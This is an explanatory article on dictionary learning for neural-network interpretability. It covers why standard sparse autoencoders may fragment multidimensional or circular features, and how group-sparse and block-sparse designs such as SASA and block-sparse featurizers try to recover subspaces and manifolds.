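# Dictionary learning designs that recover subspaces and manifolds

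## What does a standard sparse autoencoder assume about features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger network to break that state into parts a person can interpret. It is a form of dictionary learning, which means it rebuilds each data point from a learned set of vectors, the dictionary, using only a few of them at a time. In a standard SAE, every dictionary entry is a single direction. Researchers have since proposed dictionaries with larger entries, such as a plane, a local region with its own centre, a position on a curved surface, or a transformation that moves points along such a surface. They did so because some of what networks represent, such as the day of the week, does not lie along a line, and they suspect that an SAE will split such things into many pieces. A proof now supports part of this suspicion, and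 it depends on details of how an SAE works.

### From activations to latents

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often used in this literature, the activation has 768 entries. Most entries don't stand for a single feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied small networks on synthetic data and found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which the paper called superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. The network can then give features nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them.

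Superposition suggests a formula. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $f_i$, the activation is the sum $x = \sum_i f_i v_i$, with far more terms than dimensions and nearly all of them zero. An SAE tries to run this sum backwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

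The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The resulting numbers $z$ are the latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results. There are usually many more latents than activation dimensions. For example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

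Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by $\lambda$. The goal is to have few active latents, but a raw count of them has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of their sizes instead. The decoder columns normally have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the latents smaller and the columns longer. The L1 penalty pushes all the active latents towards zero, including those that should be large, and this bias is called shrinkage.

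The TopK form drops the L1 penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This removes the shrinkage caused by L1 and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

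In all these forms, one latent can contribute only a nonnegative multiple of one direction, which is geometrically a ray. The sparsity rule also counts latents individually, so two latents that together describe a single thing use as much of the TopK budget as two that describe unrelated things. The encoder adds further restrictions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which regions of activation space can activate a latent. For a ReLU encoder the region is a half-space, so a latent can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with each other, and the concepts must instead be separable by angle. A fixed $k$ also suits only concepts that all have the same dimension, which is unlikely to hold in a language model.

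### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A feature could be a direction, a subspace, or a manifold inside a subspace. If it is a direction, only its strength can vary. If it is a subspace, a flat set through the origin such as a plane, it has several coordinates, and an input can in principle take any combination of them. A manifold is a smooth, perhaps curved set that a few coordinates describe locally. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, one coordinate, the angle, is enough to specify the day, although the circle spans a plane.

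A manifold can have few intrinsic coordinates and still span a high-dimensional subspace. A helix has one intrinsic coordinate and spans three dimensions. A closed curve with coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \ldots, \cos 10\theta, \sin 10\theta$ also has one intrinsic coordinate, but it spans twenty dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "lies in a low-dimensional subspace" as a separate, stricter assumption than "has few intrinsic coordinates".

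A feature that spans a plane can sometimes be treated as two separate one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for when this works. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and breeds of dog, with one axis per breed, of the second. Real data will rarely satisfy the exact definition, so reducibility is a matter of degree. The paper reports circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On softened versions of both conditions, the weekday circle was less reducible than typical groups of SAE directions.

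This is still compatible with linearity in the sense most interpretability work relies on. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the original statement of the "linear representation hypothesis" had mixed the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more, and a circular feature can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a ray, so we can think of the whole feature as a continuous family of rays, none of which is special. On this view, continuity would make them a single feature, for instance if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

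Putting curved features into the superposition formula gives the model that much of the recent work starts from. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call it the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll M .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_M$ are low-dimensional manifolds in activation space, $S$ is the small set that is active for this input, and each active manifold contributes one point. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the ordinary sum of directions. The formula is a hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks obey it, and they describe even the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. Fel and colleagues take the same position, but they find the model useful because it separates the question of which manifolds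 are present from the question of where the activation lies on each of them. Sparsity makes sense for the first question, but a standard SAE also applies it to the second, where there is no obvious reason to want it.

### A circle, worked through

Take a feature whose values form a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and allow only one nonnegative latent to fire at a time. If a point sits at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest dictionary direction, the best available multiple of that direction has length $\cos\varphi$, and the error left over is $\sin\varphi$. With $N$ evenly spaced directions the worst point lies halfway between two neighbours, at $\varphi = \pi/N$. Keeping the error under 5% of the radius therefore requires

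$$\sin(\pi/N) \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so } N \ge 63 .$$

For 1% the number is 315. Two signed coordinates, on the other hand, reproduce every point exactly, as $\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2$.

The figure of 63 assumes that only one latent is active at a time, but a standard SAE doesn't have that limit. If two nonnegative latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reproduce the circle exactly. A trained SAE may still behave as if it were limited to one latent, because of the L1 penalty. Describing a point on the circle with signed coordinates on two perpendicular axes gives an L1 penalty of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is 1 on an axis, about 1.41 halfway between axes, and 1.27 on average. If the dictionary has a direction pointing straight at the point, the penalty is always 1. Extra directions around the circle therefore lower the penalty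 even though they add nothing to what the dictionary can express.

Engels and colleagues had already made an informal version of this argument in 2024. They reasoned that a two-vector solution needs both vectors active on most inputs, which the penalty discourages, so the dictionary is likely to learn many vectors instead. They used this effect to look for circles by clustering SAE directions.

### The covering bound

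Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise both halves of the circle example. The first result is geometric. Let a feature fill a subspace of dimension $d$, and consider all its values of length $t$, which form a sphere. Suppose a dictionary must approximate every one of them to within error $\varepsilon$, using the span of at most $k$ directions for each, with $k < d$. Then the number of directions satisfies

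$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$ and $k$ but not on the error.

The proof is a counting argument. $N$ directions form at most about $N^k$ groups of size $k$ or less. The points on the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of a group's span form a thin band, whose area shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. The bands have to cover a patch of fixed area, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

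With $k = 1$ the exponent is $d - 1$, so halving the permitted error doubles the bound for a two-dimensional feature and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional one. If the six-dimensional feature can use three directions at once, the exponent falls to 1. If it can use six, the error can be zero, because $d$ directions reproduce a $d$-dimensional feature perfectly. The bound counts spans, which extend both ways from the origin, so for the circle at 5% error it corresponds to 32 lines, while the nonnegative version needs 63 rays.

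The bound matters only if the number of latents available to a feature is below the feature's dimension, as Dalili and Mahdavi point out. When dozens of latents are active per token and the feature is two-dimensional, the geometry doesn't force the feature to fragment. The argument also requires the feature to fill at least a patch of its sphere, so the large exponents apply only to features that use all their dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions has no area on the sphere, and the number of rays needed to follow it grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, as for the circle.

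Other active features weaken the bound further. If $s$ features are active, each of length at most $t$, their subspaces overlap by at most $\mu$, and the noise is at most $\eta$, then the same inequality holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by $\varepsilon + \mu s t + \eta$. With ten active features and overlaps of 0.05, this sum is more than half the radius, and the bound gives very little information.

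### Why the L1 penalty favours extra directions

The second result concerns which solutions training favours when a good basis is already available. Dalili and Mahdavi give the dictionary exactly $d$ perpendicular directions spanning the feature's subspace, draw inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius $t$, and use the best possible code for each input under the L1 objective (with the squared error halved). That code is each coordinate moved towards zero by $\lambda$, the same shrinkage as before.

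Shrinkage leaves an error behind. When every coordinate is larger than $\lambda$, the error has size exactly $\lambda$ along each basis direction, so it points along a diagonal and has total length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$. A new latent is worth switching on whenever its direction overlaps with the remaining error by more than $\lambda$, and a diagonal direction overlaps with it by $\lambda\sqrt{d}$. So adding the diagonal lowers the loss. The same goes for any other unit direction in the subspace that is not one of the basis directions or its negative. If $c$ is the list of the new direction's coordinates in the basis, the average loss falls by at least

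$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,(\|c\|_1 - 1)^2 \cdot P ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that every coordinate of the input exceeds $\lambda$ in size and that its signs match those of $c$. The proof requires $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$, which ensures that $P$ is above zero. For the diagonal of a plane the factor multiplying $P$ is about $0.086\lambda^2$. That is small, but it is a strict gain from a direction that leaves the span of the dictionary unchanged.

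A real dictionary has a fixed size, so a direction cannot simply be added to it. Dalili and Mahdavi cover this case too. If a dictionary consists of the basis plus spare copies of basis vectors, even a slight rotation of one copy towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so the padded basis is not a local minimum.

The theorems show that the basis is unstable under the L1 objective, with optimal codes in place of a trained encoder and with a single feature present. They don't show where training ends up, so they don't support the claim, in the abstract of the paper's first version, that the descent directions drive any trained dictionary into the exponential regime. The current version doesn't make this claim. The theorems also don't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty and hence no shrinkage error for an extra direction to reduce.

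An experiment in the same paper suggests that TopK is indeed different. Dalili and Mahdavi built synthetic activations by summing four features at a time from a set of 256, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16. They then counted how many TopK latents accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With $k = 64$, the count was 2.0 for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. That is about twice the dimension, as it would be with one latent for each sign of each axis, so it looks much more like a basis than a covering. With $k = 32$, an average of eight latents per active feature, the count for sixteen-dimensional features rose to 646.8, while the count for four-dimensional ones stayed near 8. The reconstruction of the sixteen-dimensional features also fell to 47.1% of their variance. In this experiment, TopK fragmented features when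 $k$ was too small for their dimension, as expected from the covering bound, and otherwise kept them fairly compact.

SAEs trained on real models show modest signs of redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in published SAEs and compared the size of each group with the number of dimensions that explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Most of these groups may have nothing to do with a manifold, so the medians can't rule out that a few features are split into dozens of pieces. Bhalla and colleagues describe trained SAEs as stuck in a mixed state, which they call dilution, between global capture (a compact group of latents spans the whole manifold) and tiling (each latent covers a local stretch). Redundancy matters more in larger dictionaries, since Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder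 scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, identify a regime in which manifolds take up so many latents that an SAE learns far fewer features than its width suggests.

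## What did earlier work on group sparsity and subspace analysis establish?

The idea of grouping directions so that they switch on together is much older than SAEs and has two main sources. Vision scientists used it to model brain cells that respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. Statisticians used it to select whole groups of variables in a regression. Both penalized the length of each group's coefficient vector. Unlike the L1 penalty, this doesn't favor extra directions.

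### The energy model

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex act roughly as linear filters. Each one computes a weighted sum of the image, with weights that form a small pattern of light and dark stripes, so its response flips sign if a matching set of stripes moves by half a cycle. Complex cells also prefer a certain orientation and stripe width, but they keep responding as the stripes move. This makes them invariant to phase, the position of the stripes within their cycle.

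Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, built this kind of response from linear filters. Their model uses pairs of filters in quadrature, meaning that the two patterns match except for a quarter-cycle shift, and adds the squares of each pair's outputs. If stripes of strength $a$ and phase $\varphi$ produce outputs $a\cos\varphi$ and $a\sin\varphi$, the sum is $a^2$ for every phase. Adelson and Bergen proposed this "energy" as a mechanism for human motion perception, and it also became the standard model of complex cells.

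The two filters span a plane. The model keeps the energy, which is the squared length of the image's projection onto that plane, and discards the phase, which is the projection's angle.

### Independent subspace analysis

Adelson and Bergen chose their filters by hand. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) showed that similar groups of filters can be learned from photographs. Its method, independent subspace analysis (ISA), extends independent component analysis (ICA). ICA writes an image patch as a weighted sum of patterns and looks for patterns whose weights are statistically independent. ISA divides the weights into groups and requires independence between groups but not within them.

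The prior on each group depends only on its norm, meaning its length as a vector. A typical choice for group $g$ with weights $s_g$ is

$$\log p(s_g) = -\alpha\,\|s_g\|_2 + \beta ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the sparsity and $\beta$ is a constant. The density peaks at zero, so most groups should be nearly silent on most patches. At any given length it is the same in every direction, so the prior has no preference about where in the subspace an active group lies. With one weight per group, ISA reduces to ordinary ICA with a symmetric prior.

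In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer took 16-by-16-pixel patches from random places in wildlife photographs, reduced them to 160 dimensions, and fitted 40 subspaces of four dimensions each. The four filters in a subspace had about the same orientation and stripe width and nearby positions, but very different phases, so the norm of a group behaved like the output of a complex cell. Four-dimensional subspaces also gave much more tolerance to shifts than two-dimensional ones.

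Some earlier methods had found shift-invariant features only by training on neighbouring patches in succession, as in a film. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used still patches in random order, so the information about which filters belong together must be in the static images. This is encouraging for work on network activations, which may have no natural sequence of small movements to learn from. But independent subspace analysis used 160 components for data with 160 dimensions, so it didn't have to deal with superposition.

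### Amplitude and phase

ISA computes the coordinates inside each subspace, although Hyvärinen and Hoyer interpreted only their norm. Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, gave the position inside the subspace a role of its own. They model each frame $I(x,t)$ of a film as

$$I(x,t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\left[\cos\varphi_i(t)\,A_i^R(x) + \sin\varphi_i(t)\,A_i^I(x)\right] + \text{noise}.$$

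Each pair of patterns $A_i^R, A_i^I$ spans a plane. The amplitude $a_i$ is the distance from the origin in that plane, and the phase $\varphi_i$ is the angle. Training penalises large amplitudes, which makes them sparse, and also penalises sudden changes in amplitude between frames. It does not penalise the phase at this stage.

Polar coordinates suit natural images because pairs of coefficients for neighbouring patterns tend to have a circularly symmetric distribution, with many values near zero. *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland) says that the amplitude indicates whether a feature is present and the phase indicates how it has been transformed. After training, the two patterns in each pair were a quarter cycle apart, although the objective did not require this. When an edge moved steadily, the phase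 changed at a constant rate and the amplitude stayed fairly stable, while the Cartesian coordinates $a\cos\varphi$ and $a\sin\varphi$ went up and down from frame to frame.

Cadieu and Olshausen then added a second layer to model the phase changes:

$$\varphi_i(t) - \varphi_i(t-1) \approx \sum_k D_{ik}\,w_k(t).$$

Each column of $D$ is a pattern of phase shifts across all the planes, and the weights $w_k$ are sparse. With 400 pairs in the first layer and 100 columns in the second, some learned columns moved the whole patch in one direction. Others moved only part of the patch, stretched and compressed it, or warped it. Each column produced the same kind of movement in patches with quite different content. This is an early example of learning transformations as well as patterns, an approach later taken in another form with transport operators.

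The angle that the energy model discards contains useful information, at least for film. *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase* (Chuang and Olshausen, 2025) makes the same point about the standard complex-cell model, and adapts a 2012 version of Cadieu and Olshausen's approach to replace it. The training objective also affects what a subspace contains. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) found that training for slow change over time produces substantially different filters from training for sparsity, although researchers had previously thought the two principles gave the same complex-cell properties.

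### The group lasso and the block soft-threshold

In regression, a variable with several categories, such as a person's region, enters the model as several columns. It usually makes little sense to keep some of these columns and drop the rest. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, therefore extended the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, to select or drop whole groups. For groups of equal size, the group lasso penalty is

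$$\lambda \sum_g \|z_g\|_2 .$$

The group sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty on the norms of the groups. It is also the negative logarithm of the prior used in independent subspace analysis (ISA), up to a constant, so the two fields were using the same penalty.

If a block has perpendicular directions of length one and nothing else is active, the best code under this penalty has a simple form. Start with the unpenalised coordinates $z_g$ and apply the block soft-threshold:

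$$\mathrm{sh}_\lambda(z_g) = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\|z_g\|_2},\, 0\right) z_g .$$

For the code $(3, 4)$, which has norm 5, and a threshold of 1, the formula multiplies both coordinates by $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ and returns $(2.4, 3.2)$. This reduces the length from 5 to 4 but keeps the angle at 53.1 degrees. Coordinatewise shrinkage subtracts 1 from each coordinate and returns $(2, 3)$, which has an angle of 56.3 degrees. If position in the plane encodes something like the day of the week, coordinatewise shrinkage moves the point along the circle as well as towards the centre.

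The two rules can also differ on whether a feature is present. Coordinatewise shrinkage with the same threshold sets $(0.8, 0.9)$ to zero because neither number exceeds 1. The block rule keeps the feature because its norm is about 1.20, and shrinks it to roughly $(0.14, 0.15)$.

The block penalty also removes the L1 penalty's incentive to add extra directions. For a point on a circle of radius 1, the block penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta} = 1$ at every angle, so it penalizes points between the axes no more than points on them. After shrinkage, the remaining error has length $\lambda$, rather than up to $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ as under the L1 penalty. No unit vector can overlap with this error by more than $\lambda$, so adding a latent with the same penalty weight can't lower the loss. This assumes that the dictionary already has a block for the right subspace and that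 only one feature is active. The block penalty still shrinks every active feature, so the bias in strength remains.

### When can the right blocks be recovered?

With more directions than dimensions, many different codes reproduce the same activation. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, ask when an efficient algorithm will find the correct block-sparse code, given the dictionary and its division into blocks of $d$ directions. The answer depends on how much the blocks overlap. They define block coherence as

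$$\mu_B = \max_{g \neq h} \frac{1}{d}\,\rho\!\left(D_g^{\top} D_h\right),$$

where $D_g$ is the matrix of directions in block $g$ and $\rho$ is the largest singular value. If the directions in each block are perpendicular and of length one, then $\mu = d\mu_B$ is the largest cosine between any vector in one block's subspace and any vector in another's. In that case, recovery of $s$ active blocks is guaranteed if

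$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

If directions within a block overlap, the condition becomes stricter. For one-dimensional blocks, the formula is the known condition for ordinary sparse codes.

Two algorithms succeed under this condition. One finds the code that reconstructs the activation exactly and has the smallest sum of block norms, as in the group lasso. The other, block orthogonal matching pursuit, is a greedy algorithm that projects the activation onto every block, picks the block whose projection has the largest norm, refits all the chosen blocks by least squares, and repeats on what remains. It picks a correct block each time and finishes in at most $s$ steps.

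Suppose that $\mu = 0.1$ and each block has four dimensions. The block condition then guarantees recovery of up to five blocks. The ordinary condition, which ignores the grouping, counts $4s$ separate coefficients and uses the largest cosine between individual directions. That cosine can be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.1, depending on how the axes inside the blocks line up. The ordinary condition guarantees recovery of up to five blocks when the cosine is 0.025, but only one when it is 0.1. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't affect the block condition, so knowing the grouping helps most when the cosine is large.

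These guarantees are much too weak for SAEs. For a dictionary made from two orthonormal bases, Eldar and colleagues prove that $\mu$ is at least $\sqrt{d/L}$, where $L$ is the dimension of the data. With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small and four-dimensional blocks, this allows at most seven active blocks, or 28 coefficients. With single directions, the limit is 14 coefficients. SAEs often use dozens of active latents and far larger dictionaries, which tend to have larger overlaps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary because it covers the worst combination of blocks, so recovery may still work far beyond this limit. It also assumes that there is no noise and that the correct dictionary is already known.

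### Learning the dictionary with an autoencoder

Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) study the case where the dictionary has to be learned in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder multiplies the input by the transpose of the dictionary, applies the block soft-threshold, and decodes with the same dictionary. They call the threshold step "Group ReLU" because it zeroes a whole block where an ordinary ReLU would zero one latent.

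The first part of their analysis gives conditions under which one pass of the encoder finds the active blocks. The threshold must be above the largest response an inactive block can get from the active ones and below the smallest response of an active block. For example, suppose three blocks are active with norms between 4 and 5, and the largest cosine between subspaces is 0.1. If the dictionary is exactly right, an inactive block has a response of at most $3 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, and an active block has a response of at least $4 - 2 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 3$, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

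This reasoning requires a lower limit on the norm of an active block but not on its individual coordinates. Earlier analyses of sparse autoencoders did require lower limits on the coordinates. That is awkward for a circular feature, because one coordinate passes through zero whenever the point crosses an axis.

The second part shows that gradient descent then brings the dictionary close to the true one, with some error left over. The assumptions are strong. Training must start near the true dictionary, the directions in each block must be perpendicular, and overlaps must be small. The number of active blocks can be at most the logarithm of the data's dimension, which is between six and seven for 768 dimensions.

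Theodosis and colleagues ran simulations with 500 two-dimensional blocks in 950 dimensions, with three blocks active at a time. They started from a heavily perturbed copy of the true dictionary, with an average correlation of about 0.15 between the perturbed and original directions. Even with strong noise, the group-sparse autoencoder got closer to the true dictionary than a standard sparse autoencoder and identified the active coefficients better. These results support the theory somewhat beyond its formal assumptions, though the data followed the block model exactly.

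They also trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten blocks of 16 directions. K-means clusters of the resulting codes matched the digit classes with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for codes from a sparse autoencoder with 160 separate latents and 54.5% for raw pixels. The training used no labels, but using ten blocks for ten digits gave the group-sparse model some help that would not be available for a language model.

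### What if the groups are unknown?

When the dictionary is learned, the researcher doesn't have to specify in advance which directions belong together. They declare, for instance, that latents 1 to 4 form a block, and training determines which directions the block contains. But ISA and the group-sparse autoencoder both fix the number and size of the blocks, so a feature with more dimensions than a block has to be split, while one with fewer leaves spare dimensions that may hold something else.

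Topographic ICA, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced alongside their work on ISA, arranges the components on a grid and applies the sparsity penalty to overlapping neighbourhoods, each a 3-by-3 square in their experiment. After training, neighbouring filters had similar orientations, stripe widths and positions but different phases, so each neighbourhood worked much like an ISA subspace. A feature no longer has to fit within one fixed group, though the researcher still chooses the neighbourhood size.

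A group penalty can also favor putting unrelated features in the same block because they often appear together. When two features of strength 1 are both active, their total penalty is $2\lambda$ in separate blocks but only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ in a shared block, even if their values are unrelated. Such a shared block would be reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, so a multidimensional block is not enough to show that the network has a multidimensional feature.

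### From images to network activations

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun trace their featurizers to ISA, the energy model and the group lasso. The featurizers select blocks by norm, as block matching pursuit does, and one version uses the block soft-threshold. The energy model and ISA used the norm to get a response that stays the same as the input varies. The main change is that interpretability researchers also use an active block to learn what is varying. For example, the paper describes a block in the vision model DINOv3 whose coordinates follow the parts of an arch from bottom to top. Cadieu and Olshausen had already read the position inside a subspace, but mainly to model how it changes over time.

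The circular symmetry that justified their polar coordinates may not hold for other features. Shifting a set of stripes by any small amount gives another plausible image, so every phase is about equally likely. A weekday feature might instead form seven clumps on its circle, and other features might fill only a short arc. A penalty on the norm doesn't favor any of these shapes, so it can help find the plane, but the shape within the plane has to be learned from the data.

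## How does an autoencoder with subspace-valued latents work?

In 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi built the block idea into an autoencoder for network activations, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Fel and colleagues did the same that year with the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which comes in three variants. All four models have a linear encoder and decoder, like an SAE, but the step in between switches whole blocks on or off.

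### The forward pass

Suppose the dictionary has $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. Let $D_g$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions of block $g$, and $E_g$ the encoder matrix for the same block. The basic model computes

$$p_g = E_g x + c_g, \qquad z_g = \begin{cases} p_g & \text{if } \|p_g\|_2 \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g .$$

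The encoder gives every block a list of $b$ numbers, using an offset $c_g$ in some variants. The model keeps the $k$ lists with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The decoder turns each remaining list into a point in its block's subspace and adds up the points.

For a small example, take activations with four dimensions and three two-dimensional blocks. Block A spans the first two axes and block B the last two. Block C lies between them, with directions $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0,1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, there are no offsets, and $k = 1$. For the activation $x = (3, -4, 1, 0)$, the encoder produces:

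| Block | Code before selection | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) | 5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (2.83, −2.83) | 4 |

The autoencoder selects block A, so the reconstruction is $(3, -4, 0, 0)$. It omits the 1 in the third position, which accounts for about 4% of the activation's squared length.

As with the block soft-threshold, a small coordinate survives if the rest of its block is large.

When $b = 1$, the norm is an absolute value, and the model becomes a TopK SAE whose latents can be negative. Fel and colleagues use this case as their SAE baseline, so it differs slightly from the standard SAE, whose latents are nonnegative.

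### Four variants

SASA uses the forward pass above without offsets. For GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained it with 4,096 blocks of six directions and kept 20 blocks per token, so each token has up to 120 nonzero numbers. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_* .$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ is the block's reconstruction map, which takes an activation to the block's contribution. The penalty is the map's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which the map stretches its main axes. Penalising this sum tends to push small singular values to zero, much as the L1 penalty does with small latents, so a block with room for six dimensions can end up using two. The nuclear norm also equals the smallest value of $\frac{1}{2}(\|D_g\|_F^2 + \|E_g\|_F^2)$ among all encoder and decoder pairs with the same product,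 where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The penalty is therefore a form of weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's weights.

In practice, the penalty removes only some of the spare dimensions. On synthetic data with known subspaces, it lowered the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9, so the penalty did not damage the large features.

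The vanilla BSF of Fel and colleagues has almost the same architecture as SASA, with offsets and without the nuclear-norm penalty. It trains on reconstruction error and constrains each decoder block to $\|D_g\|_F \le 1$. Without such a limit, a block could double the size of its code and halve the length of its directions. The reconstruction would stay the same, but the block would rank higher and be selected more often.

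The Grassmannian BSF, named after the space of all subspaces of a given dimension, removes this freedom. The directions in each block are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder times a learned number $\gamma$ that all blocks share. Gradient steps would make the directions drift away from perpendicular, so the training code restores them every 20 steps. For a given $\gamma$, a block's norm depends only on the length of the activation's projection onto its subspace.

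The Group Lasso BSF keeps the vanilla variant's free encoder but replaces the ranking with the block soft-threshold, using a learned threshold $\theta_g$ for each block. It also adds the group lasso penalty to the loss. The number of active blocks can then vary between inputs, but this design causes some shrinkage.

| Variant | Encoder | How it selects blocks | Extra constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
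| SASA | Free | Keeps the $k$ largest norms | Nuclear norm of $D_g E_g$ |
| Vanilla BSF | Free | Keeps the $k$ largest norms | $\lVert D_g\rVert_F \le 1$ |
| Grassmannian BSF | $\gamma D_g^\top$ | Keeps the $k$ largest norms | Perpendicular unit directions in each block |
| Group Lasso BSF | Free | Soft-threshold on the norm | $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert_2$ |

Later work changes how the model is trained. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) weights the reconstruction error by how strongly it affects the robot's predicted actions. This variant reconstructs activations less accurately but preserves action probabilities better. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses the objects in an image to guide the blocks' training.

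### Why drop the ReLU?

None of the four models applies a ReLU, so codes can be negative. In the example, a ReLU would turn block A's code from $(3, -4)$ into $(3, 0)$ and change the point's direction in the plane by 53 degrees.

More generally, nonnegative multiples of two directions fill only the wedge between them. If the directions are perpendicular, the wedge covers a quarter of the plane, so a circle around the origin would need four such blocks. With perpendicular directions in three dimensions, the cone covers an eighth of the space, and in six dimensions it covers a sixty-fourth. Tilting the directions apart widens the cone, but covering a whole $b$-dimensional subspace with nonnegative coefficients takes at least $b + 1$ directions, as with the three directions 120 degrees apart that reproduce a circle. Fel and colleagues see no reason why a feature in an additive mixture of manifolds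 would stay inside such a cone.

Fel and colleagues also report that removing the ReLU matters for all three of their variants. In one experiment, they removed the ReLU from SMixAE, another design with multidimensional units, and selected its units with the block ranking. On synthetic data, the share of each feature's variance that a single unit recovered rose from about 0.71 to 0.85. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the ReLU.

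Standard SAEs provide separate evidence that some features have two signs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of these come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent one line, which a signed latent could represent with a single direction. This pairing is strongest among the most frequently active latents.

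This is weaker evidence about rare features, many of which may well be rays. Signed latents also have a drawback, since one latent can represent two unrelated features at opposite ends of its axis if they never appear together. A larger block can combine even more such features.

### How to read a block

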